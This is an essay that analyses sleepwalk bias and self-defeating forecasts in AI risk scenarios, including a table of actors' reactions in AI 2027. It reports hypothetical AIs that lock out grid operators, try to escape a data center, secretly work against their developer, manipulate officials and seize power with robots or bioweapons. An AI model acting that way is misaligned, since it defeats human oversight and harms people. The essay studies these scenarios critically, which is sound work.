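# Sleepwalk bias and unresponsive actors in AI future scenarios

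## What is sleepwalk bias?

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gave the tendency its name. It matters for artificial intelligence because many stories about the future of AI need governments, companies and the public to do very little while the systems grow more powerful. An invented example:

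> In March 2029 an AI agent that manages a regional power grid locks out its operators, and four hundred people die before engineers can cut it off. In May the developer releases a more capable version, which most of the world's utilities buy. By 2032 the agent's successors run the economy, and nobody can switch them off.

The engineering in this story may be fine, but between the first sentence and the second, none of the affected parties reacts to the disaster. Utilities all over the world buy a product that killed four hundred people two months earlier, and their insurers apparently don't object. No regulator suspends the agent, no rival developer uses the failure in its advertising, and the victims' families don't sue. All these parties have just acquired a strong reason to behave differently. A writer could repair the story by explaining why they don't (perhaps the developer hid the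 cause), but as it stands, the plot depends on half a dozen separate failures to react and explains none of them.

People who work on AI have published stories much like it. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) quotes a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In the story, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and another model tries to start a cult that will free it from its data center. The public forgets such news as quickly as it forgot oil spills in the 2010s. Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them expect many more, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would worry them quite differently. He objects to how the people in the story behave, not to Hobbhahn's technical forecasts.

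### How strong the claim is

Schubert writes that we often "underestimate the degree to which people will act to avoid adverse outcomes". His few examples include Marx's expectation that ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and the millennium computer bug. He picked these cases rather than drawing a sample, so they make the bias plausible but don't measure it.

He concludes only that if people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) share the bias, they have a *pro tanto* reason to worry somewhat less, meaning a reason that carries some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. He isn't sure they share it, because they have thought about these questions a lot and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

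In the comments under the post, one reader brought up the cartoonist Scott Adams's "Law of Slow Moving Disasters", which holds that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow disaster it can see coming. Schubert did not accept the comparison. A single counterexample would refute Adams's law, while Schubert's claim allows for many. Under his claim, people could still be too optimistic about existential risk overall, if another error toward optimism outweighs sleepwalk bias.

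Another reader listed the outbreak of the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert asked whether these were simply cases of sleepwalking, or cases in which observers had wrongly predicted that somebody would act. Only the latter count against his claim, which is about the average gap between expected and actual conduct.

Suppose forecasters consider a hundred possible disasters and give each a 40 percent chance that people will fail to act. In eighty of them, people actually fail 10 percent of the time. In the other twenty, which are harder, they fail 85 percent of the time. That makes 8 + 17 = 25 failures where the forecasters expected 40, so the forecasters show sleepwalk bias overall. But in the twenty harder cases they expected 8 failures and there were 17. Schubert guesses that real forecasts are roughly like this, with predicted sleepwalking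 varying less from case to case than actual sleepwalking does. He also lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, such as a very fast catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept his claim about the average and still think that AI is one of the harder cases.

Schubert cautioned that it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias weaken efforts against existential risk, given the stakes and how neglected the problem was. A self-defeating prediction becomes less likely to come true because people hear it and act. Forecasts of doom are the familiar kind, but optimistic forecasts can also be self-defeating if people ease off after hearing that somebody will surely deal with the problem.

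An essay that builds on his post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, points out that some forecasts of this sort cannot be accurate, because publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose people act only if the published chance of disaster exceeds 20 percent, and acting cuts the true chance from 50 percent to 5. No single published number can then be accurate, since the true chance is 5 percent after any forecast above 20 percent and 50 percent after any other. The essay recommends conditional predictions instead, in this case "50 percent if nobody acts, 5 percent if they do". Both parts can be correct whatever the audience does.

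### Scenarios and the actors in them

The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2023), describes scenarios as plausible accounts of how the future may develop, based on a "coherent and internally consistent set ...". An actor is any party in a scenario that can make choices, such as a government, a firm, the public, a rival developer or a foreign state. An unresponsive actor behaves the same way even when its information, its interests or the dangers it faces change. A scenario is internally consistent if all its parts, including each actor's behavior, could be true together.

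Checking scenarios for consistency can be quite mechanical. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how officials built an earlier set of AI scenarios in 2023. They chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or inconsistent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the final five.

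The power-grid story might well pass a check at that level, since poor safety and wide adoption can coexist as broad conditions. The inconsistency appears only when one asks what a particular utility would do in May 2029, with the March deaths still in the news.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slower takeoff leaves time for more elections, lawsuits and bills. Barnett recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, once expected takeoff to last hours or weeks. Other writers have assumed years.

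A warning shot is a visible AI failure that does limited harm and could prompt action before a worse one. The reference entry *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano, and gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data center but is stopped before it does much damage. In the power-grid story, the March incident is a warning shot that nobody heeds.

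### Predictions, warnings and baselines

To judge whether a scenario has sleepwalk bias, one has to know what kind of statement it makes. A prediction states what the author expects to happen, including how people will react. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a prediction in this sense. It describes itself as a "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the most important points, including government involvement. But he put the specific goals that the AIs acquire in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and said that anything so specific is bound to be unlikely.

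The scenario also has two endings. The authors thought the one in which the race continues was more likely, and they wrote the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would look like. A critic who thinks the team expects too little of governments can therefore fairly object to the main story and the race ending, but has much less reason to object to the slowdown ending.

A warning states what will happen unless someone acts. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a warning about superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. If governments banned superintelligence and everyone lived, that would not refute the title.

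A no-policy baseline deliberately leaves out new policy so that policies can be tested against it. Climate researchers have long used such baselines. The IPCC (2014) says in its glossary that baseline scenarios are "not intended to be predictions" and serve to show what emissions would be without further effort. The five AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science also leave out any intervention by the UK government. The government's inaction in them is not a flaw, because readers are meant to supply its response themselves.

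The exemption covers only the actor that the baseline assumes will not respond. In the "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and developers and foreign governments race at the expense of safety. A reader may reasonably ask whether they would keep racing as the danger grew. But the officials attach no probabilities to the scenario, so this would be a complaint about internal consistency rather than sleepwalk bias, which is an error in predicting what people will do.

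In practice the kinds get mixed, sometimes within one document. The same British report lists among its key findings that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention". This is a warning, but anyone who repeats it without the last three words turns it into something close to a prediction, and a gloomier one than the officials made.

Recommendations need similar care, because a plan can describe responsive governments without predicting that real ones will respond. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its scenario, *AI 2027*, with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, under which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown. The governments in the plan are responsive, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, told the news site Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the right course was worth recommending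 even to an audience that would probably ignore it. The plan is therefore not good evidence that he trusts governments too much.

### Will they react, in time, and will it work?

People can also make the opposite error of trusting too much that others will prevent a disaster, such as assuming that diplomats will work something out or that a ship has enough lifeboats. Commenters under Schubert's post called this "anti-sleepwalk bias". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticizes a version of it in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025). Her colleagues had repeatedly told her that they just had to hope for a small disaster, after which everyone would see that the safety advocates had been right.

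To show why she doubts it, Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a bad firmware update, and lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Her story ends much like the power-grid story, with most people carrying on as before, but hers explains their inaction at every step. For a long while, nobody knows what has happened. A single imagined case shows that a writer can make inaction believable, and roughly how much work that takes, but it can't show that inaction is likely.

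A comment under the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an event is a warning shot or a minor bug with an easy patch. This is why the definition above uses the words "could prompt". If only events that prompted action counted as warning shots, the hopeful forecast that warning shots will lead to action would be true by definition.

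Yudkowsky and Soares also call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world respond competently. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the response to AI's warning signs up to August 2025 as closer to "no response" than to "a bad response". They could imagine a minimal response to a large, obvious shock, or one that backfires. But they accept that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to get superintelligence banned, if people in government had prepared for such a moment.

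So there are three separate questions here. Will the actors react? Will they react in time? Will the reaction work? Arguments about sleepwalk bias often treat an answer to one as an answer to all. A rough formula keeps them apart:

P(disaster averted) = P(react) × P(in time, if they react) × P(works, if in time)

Put 50 percent on each factor and the chance of averting the disaster is 12.5 percent. Now suppose the forecaster had sleepwalk bias, and the chance of a reaction should have been 90 percent. The product rises to 22.5 percent. That is a big correction to one factor, and disaster is still much the likelier outcome. (The formula ignores second attempts, which an early reaction makes possible.)

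Hobbhahn and Schubert were disagreeing about the first factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that also bears on this factor. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The figure doesn't show whether the restriction would come soon enough or do any good.

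Whether actors respond in time depends on the response lag, the time between the first usable sign of a danger and a measure that reduces it. A two-year lag is harmless if takeoff lasts ten years and the signs come early, but fatal if takeoff lasts one year. A late strong reaction, meaning a forceful response that comes only once danger is near, is clearly a response but may still come too late. The event that prompts a response can also use up the time left to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that grades possible warning shots, notes that a severe AI-caused pandemic could leave governments too busy with the sick to govern AI, while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

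Governments may react to AI without making it much safer. Barnett expected substantial AI regulation by default, but still thought it plausible that governments would act aggressively and barely change the risk of extinction because their measures were badly designed. A reaction can also push in the wrong direction. According to the same post on warning shots, a pandemic or a cyberattack would likely lead to calls for more AI as a defense. The power-grid story could end the same way even if regulators didn't sleepwalk. They could ban the agent within a week and enforce the ban perfectly, while a developer in a country outside their reach trains something worse.

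## Why would a writer leave out the reactions?

Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. If a writer assumes that the computing power behind the largest AI systems quadruples every year, one calculation gives the growth over five years, a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. If the writer adds five actors, each of whom chooses once a year to do nothing, tighten the rules or speed up, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations in the first year and about 850 billion possible paths over five years. The writer has to pick one, and the easiest is the one in which everybody keeps doing what they did last year.

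Schubert gives this as one of two main causes in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, though he offers no data on how much it matters. People take the same shortcut in ordinary planning. Karthik Tadepalli's *General equilibrium thinking* (2022) contrasts choosing an action as if everyone else's behavior were fixed with choosing it on the assumption that others will adjust. For instance, a career guide with thousands of readers can turn a field with too few workers into one with too many. Tadepalli concedes that it is hard to account for others' adjustments rigorously, and that treating their behavior as fixed is often more realistic for someone who is small relative to the world. That justification doesn't apply to a story in which AI transforms the economy, because almost everyone in it has a reason to adjust.

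### Predictions that double as warnings

Schubert's other main cause is that people don't clearly separate predicting a disaster from warning of one. He also suggests why someone might prefer to predict. Everyone knows that people will respond to a serious danger, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" describes a situation that nobody expects. A prediction that disaster is likely despite what people will do to prevent it is much more alarming, so a writer who wants action has a motive to leave out "if nobody acts".

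*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* applies this to climate scientists, who it says sound more cautious in their papers than in the popular media. If they publicly allowed for society's response, they might reduce the worry that drives it. This is a plausible guess about their motives.

Readers can also drop the condition from a prediction. A commenter under Schubert's post objected to the usual story that Thomas Malthus predicted the world would run out of food. According to the commenter, Malthus said this would happen if population grew without limit, and added that it didn't have to.

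The essay suggests that unstated conditions may also explain part of the wide disagreement about AI risk. Suppose two researchers agree that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if companies and governments do little, and 5 percent if they respond strongly. One thinks a strong response is 10 percent likely, and the other thinks it is 90 percent likely. Their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe are then about 46 percent and 10 percent. They could argue about the technology without realizing that they disagree only about the response.

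### Other people as younger siblings

In a comment under Tadepalli's post, Schubert linked his point to the "younger sibling syndrome", a term the social theorist Jon Elster uses in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007). The phrase is based on a remark by the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that we spontaneously view other people as younger siblings. We know from introspection that we deliberate and plan, but we don't easily credit others with the same capacity.

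Elster's main example is the hog cycle. Farmers must decide a year ahead how many hogs to raise. When the price is high, each farmer expects it to stay high and raises more. The others do the same, and the next year's glut pushes the price down. Each farmer then expects low prices and cuts back, which causes a shortage. Every farmer feels free to change his own output but tacitly assumes that the others will mechanically repeat last year's.

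Some of the evidence is experimental. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to the target, two-thirds of the average, wins. The target can't be above 67, because the average can't exceed 100. Once everyone sees this, the target can't be above 44 either, and so on down to 0. Few players choose 0. The average choice is around 35, roughly two-thirds of 50, which is what players would choose if they thought everyone else was picking at random. Elster notes that the typical player might instead assume that the others go through two rounds of this reasoning, and then go through a third. On either reading, players assume that others think less far ahead than they themselves do. This is only indirect evidence that the same habit distorts disaster forecasts, because a number game is very different from a forecast about governments.

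A writer with the syndrome might plan an AI's moves five steps ahead but never have the insurance industry respond. The syndrome can also make a scenario too optimistic. Many of Elster's examples are policies that failed because people adapted to them. Laws against dismissing workers after two years led employers to offer temporary contracts, and when Chicago began to punish poorly performing schools in 1996, teachers inflated grades. A scenario in which a government licenses AI developers and every developer complies makes the same mistake, because it ignores how developers might adapt to the rules.

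Elster also notes that the hog cycle can end once farmers understand it, but overfishing may continue even when boat owners foresee the collapse of the stock, because each does better by fishing whatever the others do. If AI developers face similar incentives to race, a writer can credit them with perfect foresight and still have them race.

### Doubt that governments can act

Some writers leave out the government's reaction because they don't believe there would be one, or not one worth mentioning. People in AI safety call this outlook "civilizational inadequacy", meaning that society's institutions handle large problems badly. Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) argues that it misled forecasters, himself included, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected governments to be slow and incoherent, which he thinks was right, but many also expected weak measures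 or poor compliance, which was a separate claim. By Martin's account, British government advisers made a similar mistake when they were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. His examples show how easily people can go from expecting bad planning to expecting inaction, but not how common the error was, because he was looking for forecasts that had erred in this direction.

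Martin quotes an argument against the second claim from the philosopher Will MacAskill. If the United States counted only its own 300 million people, one percentage point of extinction risk would amount to three million expected deaths. If it valued each life at $10 million (a figure added here for illustration), it should be willing to pay $30 trillion to remove that one point. MacAskill concludes that something must have gone wildly wrong if a country doesn't act on such a risk. That can happen, and a country can't spend the money until enough of its people believe in the risk. Governments may well fail to act, but his argument means that a writer who relies on that premise should show in the story what stops them.

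### Leaving out policy on purpose

The Government Office for Science had a different reason for leaving the UK government's reaction out of its June 2026 scenarios, which serve as no-policy baselines. To find out what a retraining scheme would achieve, an official has to compare a future with the scheme to the same future without it. If the scenarios already included a government that retrains displaced workers, the scheme would appear to add almost nothing. Leaving policy out also lets departments test different policies against the same five futures.

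Leaving out the government's reactions makes Britain look strange. In the scenario "Transformation Economy", AI can do most remote work from 2029, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs. There are large protests, and AI has become the decisive political issue. A real government would surely try something, if only to survive the next election. Other actors in the set of scenarios do respond. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards, and the US government uses various policies to steer its leading AI companies.

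The omission also affects parts of the story that aren't about policy. The officials acknowledge that public trust could be among the most important influences on how widely people use AI, particularly if distrust leads to heavy government intervention. The scenarios exclude such intervention, so their account of adoption leaves out a constraint that the officials themselves consider important.

The document states plainly that its scenarios are not predictions, but it is easy to misread. The stories are written in the present tense, like news reports ("AI pushes unemployment to recession-era levels"), and the summary also contains real forecasts, such as that AI systems will likely work with more autonomy by 2030. Anyone who quotes a sentence from a story and adds "according to the British government" turns it into a forecast that the officials never made. Climate baselines have been misread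 in the same way. And if ministers act on the scenario and keep unemployment low, someone may later list it as a failed prediction.

### When the forecast changes the risk

Let p be the probability of disaster that a forecaster announces, and let f(p) be the actual probability once people have heard the announcement and reacted. A public prediction is correct if

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Take an invented case in which people react gradually:

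f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the forecaster announces no risk, nobody acts and the risk is 0.6, which is the figure that belongs in a warning. But announcing 0.6 makes people act, and the risk falls to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the forecaster then corrects the announcement to 0.3, people relax and the risk rises to 0.45. Announcing 0.45 gives 0.375, and announcing 0.375 gives 0.4125. The figures settle where the announced risk p equals the risk after people react, so p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4.

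In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this sort of chase between forecast and reaction that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible. Juan Carlos Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the argument from Morgenstern onward. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) describes the converse, the self-defeating prophecy, as a prediction that prevents the event it predicts.

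The formal reply came in 1954, in two separate papers. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate or the one who is behind (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Both papers showed that a correct public prediction exists if the predicted quantity stays within bounds and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

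For a single probability, the proof is short. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. If f is continuous, the gap can't change sign without passing through zero, so p = f(p) for some p. For several quantities at once, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

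If announcing a higher risk p never raises the actual risk, exactly one announcement can be correct, because the actual risk minus p falls steadily as p rises. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, several announcements can be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical bank for which a newspaper could correctly announce a 10, a 60 or a 90 percent chance of a run. Accuracy therefore gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the harmless 10 percent forecast.

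Continuity fails if people act only above some threshold, as in the earlier example where no published number could be accurate. Suppose the risk drops to 0.1 when the announced risk is at least 0.5, and otherwise stays at 0.6. The table compares this threshold reaction with the gradual one.

| Announced risk | Actual risk, gradual reaction | Actual risk, threshold reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
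| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the last column, no announcement can be correct, because the curve jumps straight over the point where the two numbers would have met.

Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel thought the assumption of smooth reactions violated what we know of society, so the theorem would rarely apply. A law that takes effect at a fixed risk level would certainly produce a jump. But forecasters seldom know exactly where a threshold lies, and their uncertainty smooths the curve. Suppose that in the threshold case they know only that the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. Within that range, the risk as they see it is f(p) = 1.6 − 2.5p, and a correct prediction reappears at about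 0.46.

Even when a correct prediction exists, the forecaster may have no way of finding it. If the reaction is stronger than the gradual one, with f(p) = 0.8 − p (and zero for any p above 0.8), the fixed point is again 0.4. But a forecaster who starts by announcing 0.6 makes the true risk 0.2. Correcting the announcement to 0.2 makes the risk 0.6, and the forecaster alternates between the two forever. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem shows only that a correct prediction exists. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they had to defend it against a philosopher who took it to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public after a run of failed predictions.

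To go straight to that number, the forecaster must know f. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster must therefore know how far people will believe the forecast. He calls this requirement stringent, and for a danger without precedent it seems almost impossible to meet. James Jordan (1980) also found, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that once outcomes are uncertain, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

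Perdomo shows how to avoid the problem of jumps if the forecaster may randomize and has many similar cases to learn from. In the threshold example, a forecaster could announce 50 percent in about 22 percent of cases and 49 percent in the rest. The average announcement and the share of cases that end in disaster would then both be about 49 percent. But each individual announcement would still be badly wrong, so the method is little help to anyone forecasting a single catastrophe. Perdomo warns that a forecast can match the outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation between them.

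The formula f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p also assumes that alarm makes people more careful. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. If a forecast of doom implies that nobody is doing enough to protect the common good, hermits will step in and trackers will give up. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, warns about the second group, since a trusted gloomy forecast could cause panic, resource grabs or resignation and so help bring about what it describes. Calling a forecast about AI self-defeating therefore requires some idea of which kind of people heard it.

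### Scoring old disaster forecasts

Suppose there are a hundred separate dangers, each with the gradual reaction f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Forecasters who announce 60 percent every time will see about thirty disasters, and their record will look terrible. Forecasters who announce 40 percent will see about forty, so their record will look perfect even though about ten more disasters happened.

Whether the first group made a mistake depends on what they meant. Their 60 percent was exactly right as a warning about what would happen if nobody reacted, but 30 points too high as a prediction, because it left out the reaction, which is sleepwalk bias. Anyone scoring an old forecast therefore has to decide which kind of statement it was before counting it as wrong, and the author may never have decided.

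A forecaster shouldn't claim credit for every disaster that failed to arrive. If hardly anybody read the forecast, it can't have defeated itself, and f is practically flat. One check is to ask what the forecaster would have written in a sealed envelope that nobody would open until afterward. People might still have learned of the danger elsewhere and prevented the disaster. A sealed prediction that ignored this possibility would be biased in Schubert's sense, and the forecaster couldn't excuse it by saying that publication had changed the outcome.

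A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if people act and what will happen if they don't. It is fairer to score than an unconditional forecast but harder to check. If people act, only the first prediction can be tested directly. The second has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as what happened in comparable places that did less.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't avoid the problem either. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the announced probability and the outcome (1 for a disaster, 0 for none), so lower is better. When forecasts can't affect outcomes, forecasters get their best expected score by being honest. But suppose announcing a probability p changes the true risk to f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing the correct 40 percent gives an expected score of 0.24. Announcing 42.5 percent gives a slightly better 0.23875, even though the true risk is then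 only 38.75 percent. The exaggeration improves the score because it pushes the risk further from even odds, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts can't affect outcomes fails for some reactions, and in their simulations errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

When a disaster predicted in an old forecast didn't happen, the most important question is whether anyone acted to prevent it. If people worked hard to stop it, the forecaster may have judged the danger correctly but underestimated how people would respond. If nobody did anything, the forecaster probably misjudged the danger, and the case is not evidence of sleepwalk bias.

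## Do AI scenarios show actors who fail to react?

Some AI scenarios show actors who fail to react, but others show many reactions that come too late or achieve nothing. Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 story includes both. In the 2030s, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and somebody uses it to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. No major law follows, and a week later the news is covering other topics. In the 2040s, an AI that controls robots builds an army, takes hostages and kills the police unit that comes to free them. Engineers eventually turn the AI off through a backdoor in its code. The next day, the robots are back at their normal jobs with their memories wiped.

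At one point the public in the story does demand regulation of AI companies, much as people demanded regulation of banks after 2008, and governments pass some laws that achieve almost nothing. Hobbhahn says the laws achieve so little because AI is hard to define legally, and because officials have close ties to the companies and fear losing the tax revenue. He says much less about why nobody stays frightened, remarking only that technology changed but news consumers didn't.

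Schubert replied that AI disasters would alarm people more than oil spills do. He also thought that governments were stronger relative to economic incentives than Hobbhahn assumed, and he wasn't convinced that their measures would be so misdirected. He found it notable that Hobbhahn was more pessimistic than he was about both public concern and governments, since the two questions are fairly independent. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because if two people disagree on two unrelated questions, there is a one in four chance that a given one of them is the more pessimistic on both.

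The later incidents are harder to believe than the first. By the end of the 2040s, AIs have killed thousands of people in several attempts to gain power, and companies go on building them because the companies keep the profits while others bear the damage. That explains why the companies would want to continue, but not why a government would let them when robots have just killed its police officers.

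### *AI 2027*, actor by actor

The charge of passivity is much harder to make against *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its main characters are OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, and from Agent-4 onward they secretly work against the company. In October 2027 a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and the story then splits into two endings. The table lists the main reactions.

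| Actor | Before the split | Race ending | Slowdown ending, October and November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | February 2027: tightens OpenBrain's security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. August: restricts chip exports further. October: sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain | November 2027: turns down a treaty to pause AI | Shuts down five rival companies' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
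| Congress | October 2027: sends out subpoenas | Passes no law on AI | Passes a few payments for displaced workers |
| Public | Late 2026: 10,000 people protest in Washington. October 2027: massive backlash | November 2027: mostly supports talks with China. December: optimism | Turns increasingly against AI |
| OpenBrain | September 2027: safety team asks to suspend Agent-4 | Makes quick fixes, then trusts Agent-5 | Brings in outside researchers and shuts Agent-4 down |
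| Rival US companies | July 2027: push for rules to slow OpenBrain | No further part | Accept the takeover in return for concessions |
| China | Mid-2026: begins to nationalize AI research. February 2027: steals Agent-2. August: seeks arms control | November 2027: offers major concessions for a pause | DeepCent keeps racing |
| US allies | October 2027: hold summits to demand a pause | 2029: watch the arms buildup in horror | Not among the stated reasons for the slowdown |

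The White House in this story reacts every few months, but mostly to China and hardly at all to the risk of losing control of AI. By the time OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February, the company's safety team has found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but the officials are more interested in using it for cyberwarfare. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, and the President, on the advice of tech industry leaders, settles for stricter security. In August a small group does plan for an AI that goes rogue, and this leads to an agreement to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers.

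The endings then depend on a single vote by the Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two of the ten members would have to change their minds to change the outcome. The story doesn't assume that governments sleepwalk, since their representatives come close to stopping the project in one version and do stop it in the other.

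Congress's failure to react is less convincing. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. That's a fair explanation in February 2027, when only about 250 people, apart from Chinese spies, know what Agent-2 can do. But after the October leak, Congress is no longer out of the loop, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. In the race ending, the story mentions no result from their subpoenas. In the slowdown ending, Congress passes payments for workers, so the authors evidently think it can act quickly on something.

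The public's mood also changes abruptly in the race ending. In July, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve. In October they read that its secret AI is out of control. By the holidays the mood is "incredible optimism", with a booming economy and impressive new apps. AI 2027 attributes part of this to Agent-5, which is manipulating officials by then. But only a small elite can talk to it directly, so it would have about two months to win over everyone else through politicians and products.

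In both endings, no official tries to stop OpenBrain from releasing a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini in July. Shortly before the release, outside evaluators find that a modified version can guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. The stated reassurance is that nobody can misuse the model while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers. Yet China stole the weights of Agent-2 from those servers five months earlier. Even though officials believe they have since fixed the security, one would expect at least some of them to object to the release.

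The allies come closest to being unresponsive actors. Their early silence is understandable, because OpenBrain's promise to show models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment covers only models it releases outside the company. When the truth comes out, they are furious and hold summits. In the race ending, they then do nothing of consequence for two years while two superpowers hand their armies over to AI. Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, appears in that ending only as a place China might blockade or invade. A government with that much leverage would surely try to use it, if only to protect itself.

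Much of the remaining inaction depends on speed. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, and AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. A response that takes longer than two or three months therefore comes too late. But AI 2027 also says that progress over 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months from March to December become 45 months, with a presidential election along the way, and two months of public alarm become ten. The subpoenas could then lead to hearings and perhaps to a law. A reader who expects a slower takeoff therefore can't just spread the same events over more time and assume that everyone would behave the same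 way.

### Do everyone else's defenses stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the leading AI in the race ending acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they are. In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin thinks people who could cure those could protect themselves much better against germs.

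He gives rough figures. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. If the effects don't overlap, they multiply:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

So if each infected person would otherwise infect 18 others, which is near the top of the usual range for measles, the measures bring that down to one and the outbreak stops growing. The individual factors are guesses, and Buterin puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He adds that monitoring the environment for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for a weapon to spread unnoticed.

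His defenses don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing. He expects AI to help defenders in computer security too, because developers could use the same bug-finding tools as attackers and fix their code before releasing it. To protect people from an extremely persuasive AI, he wants them to have a slightly weaker AI of their own that analyzes what the persuasive one tells them.

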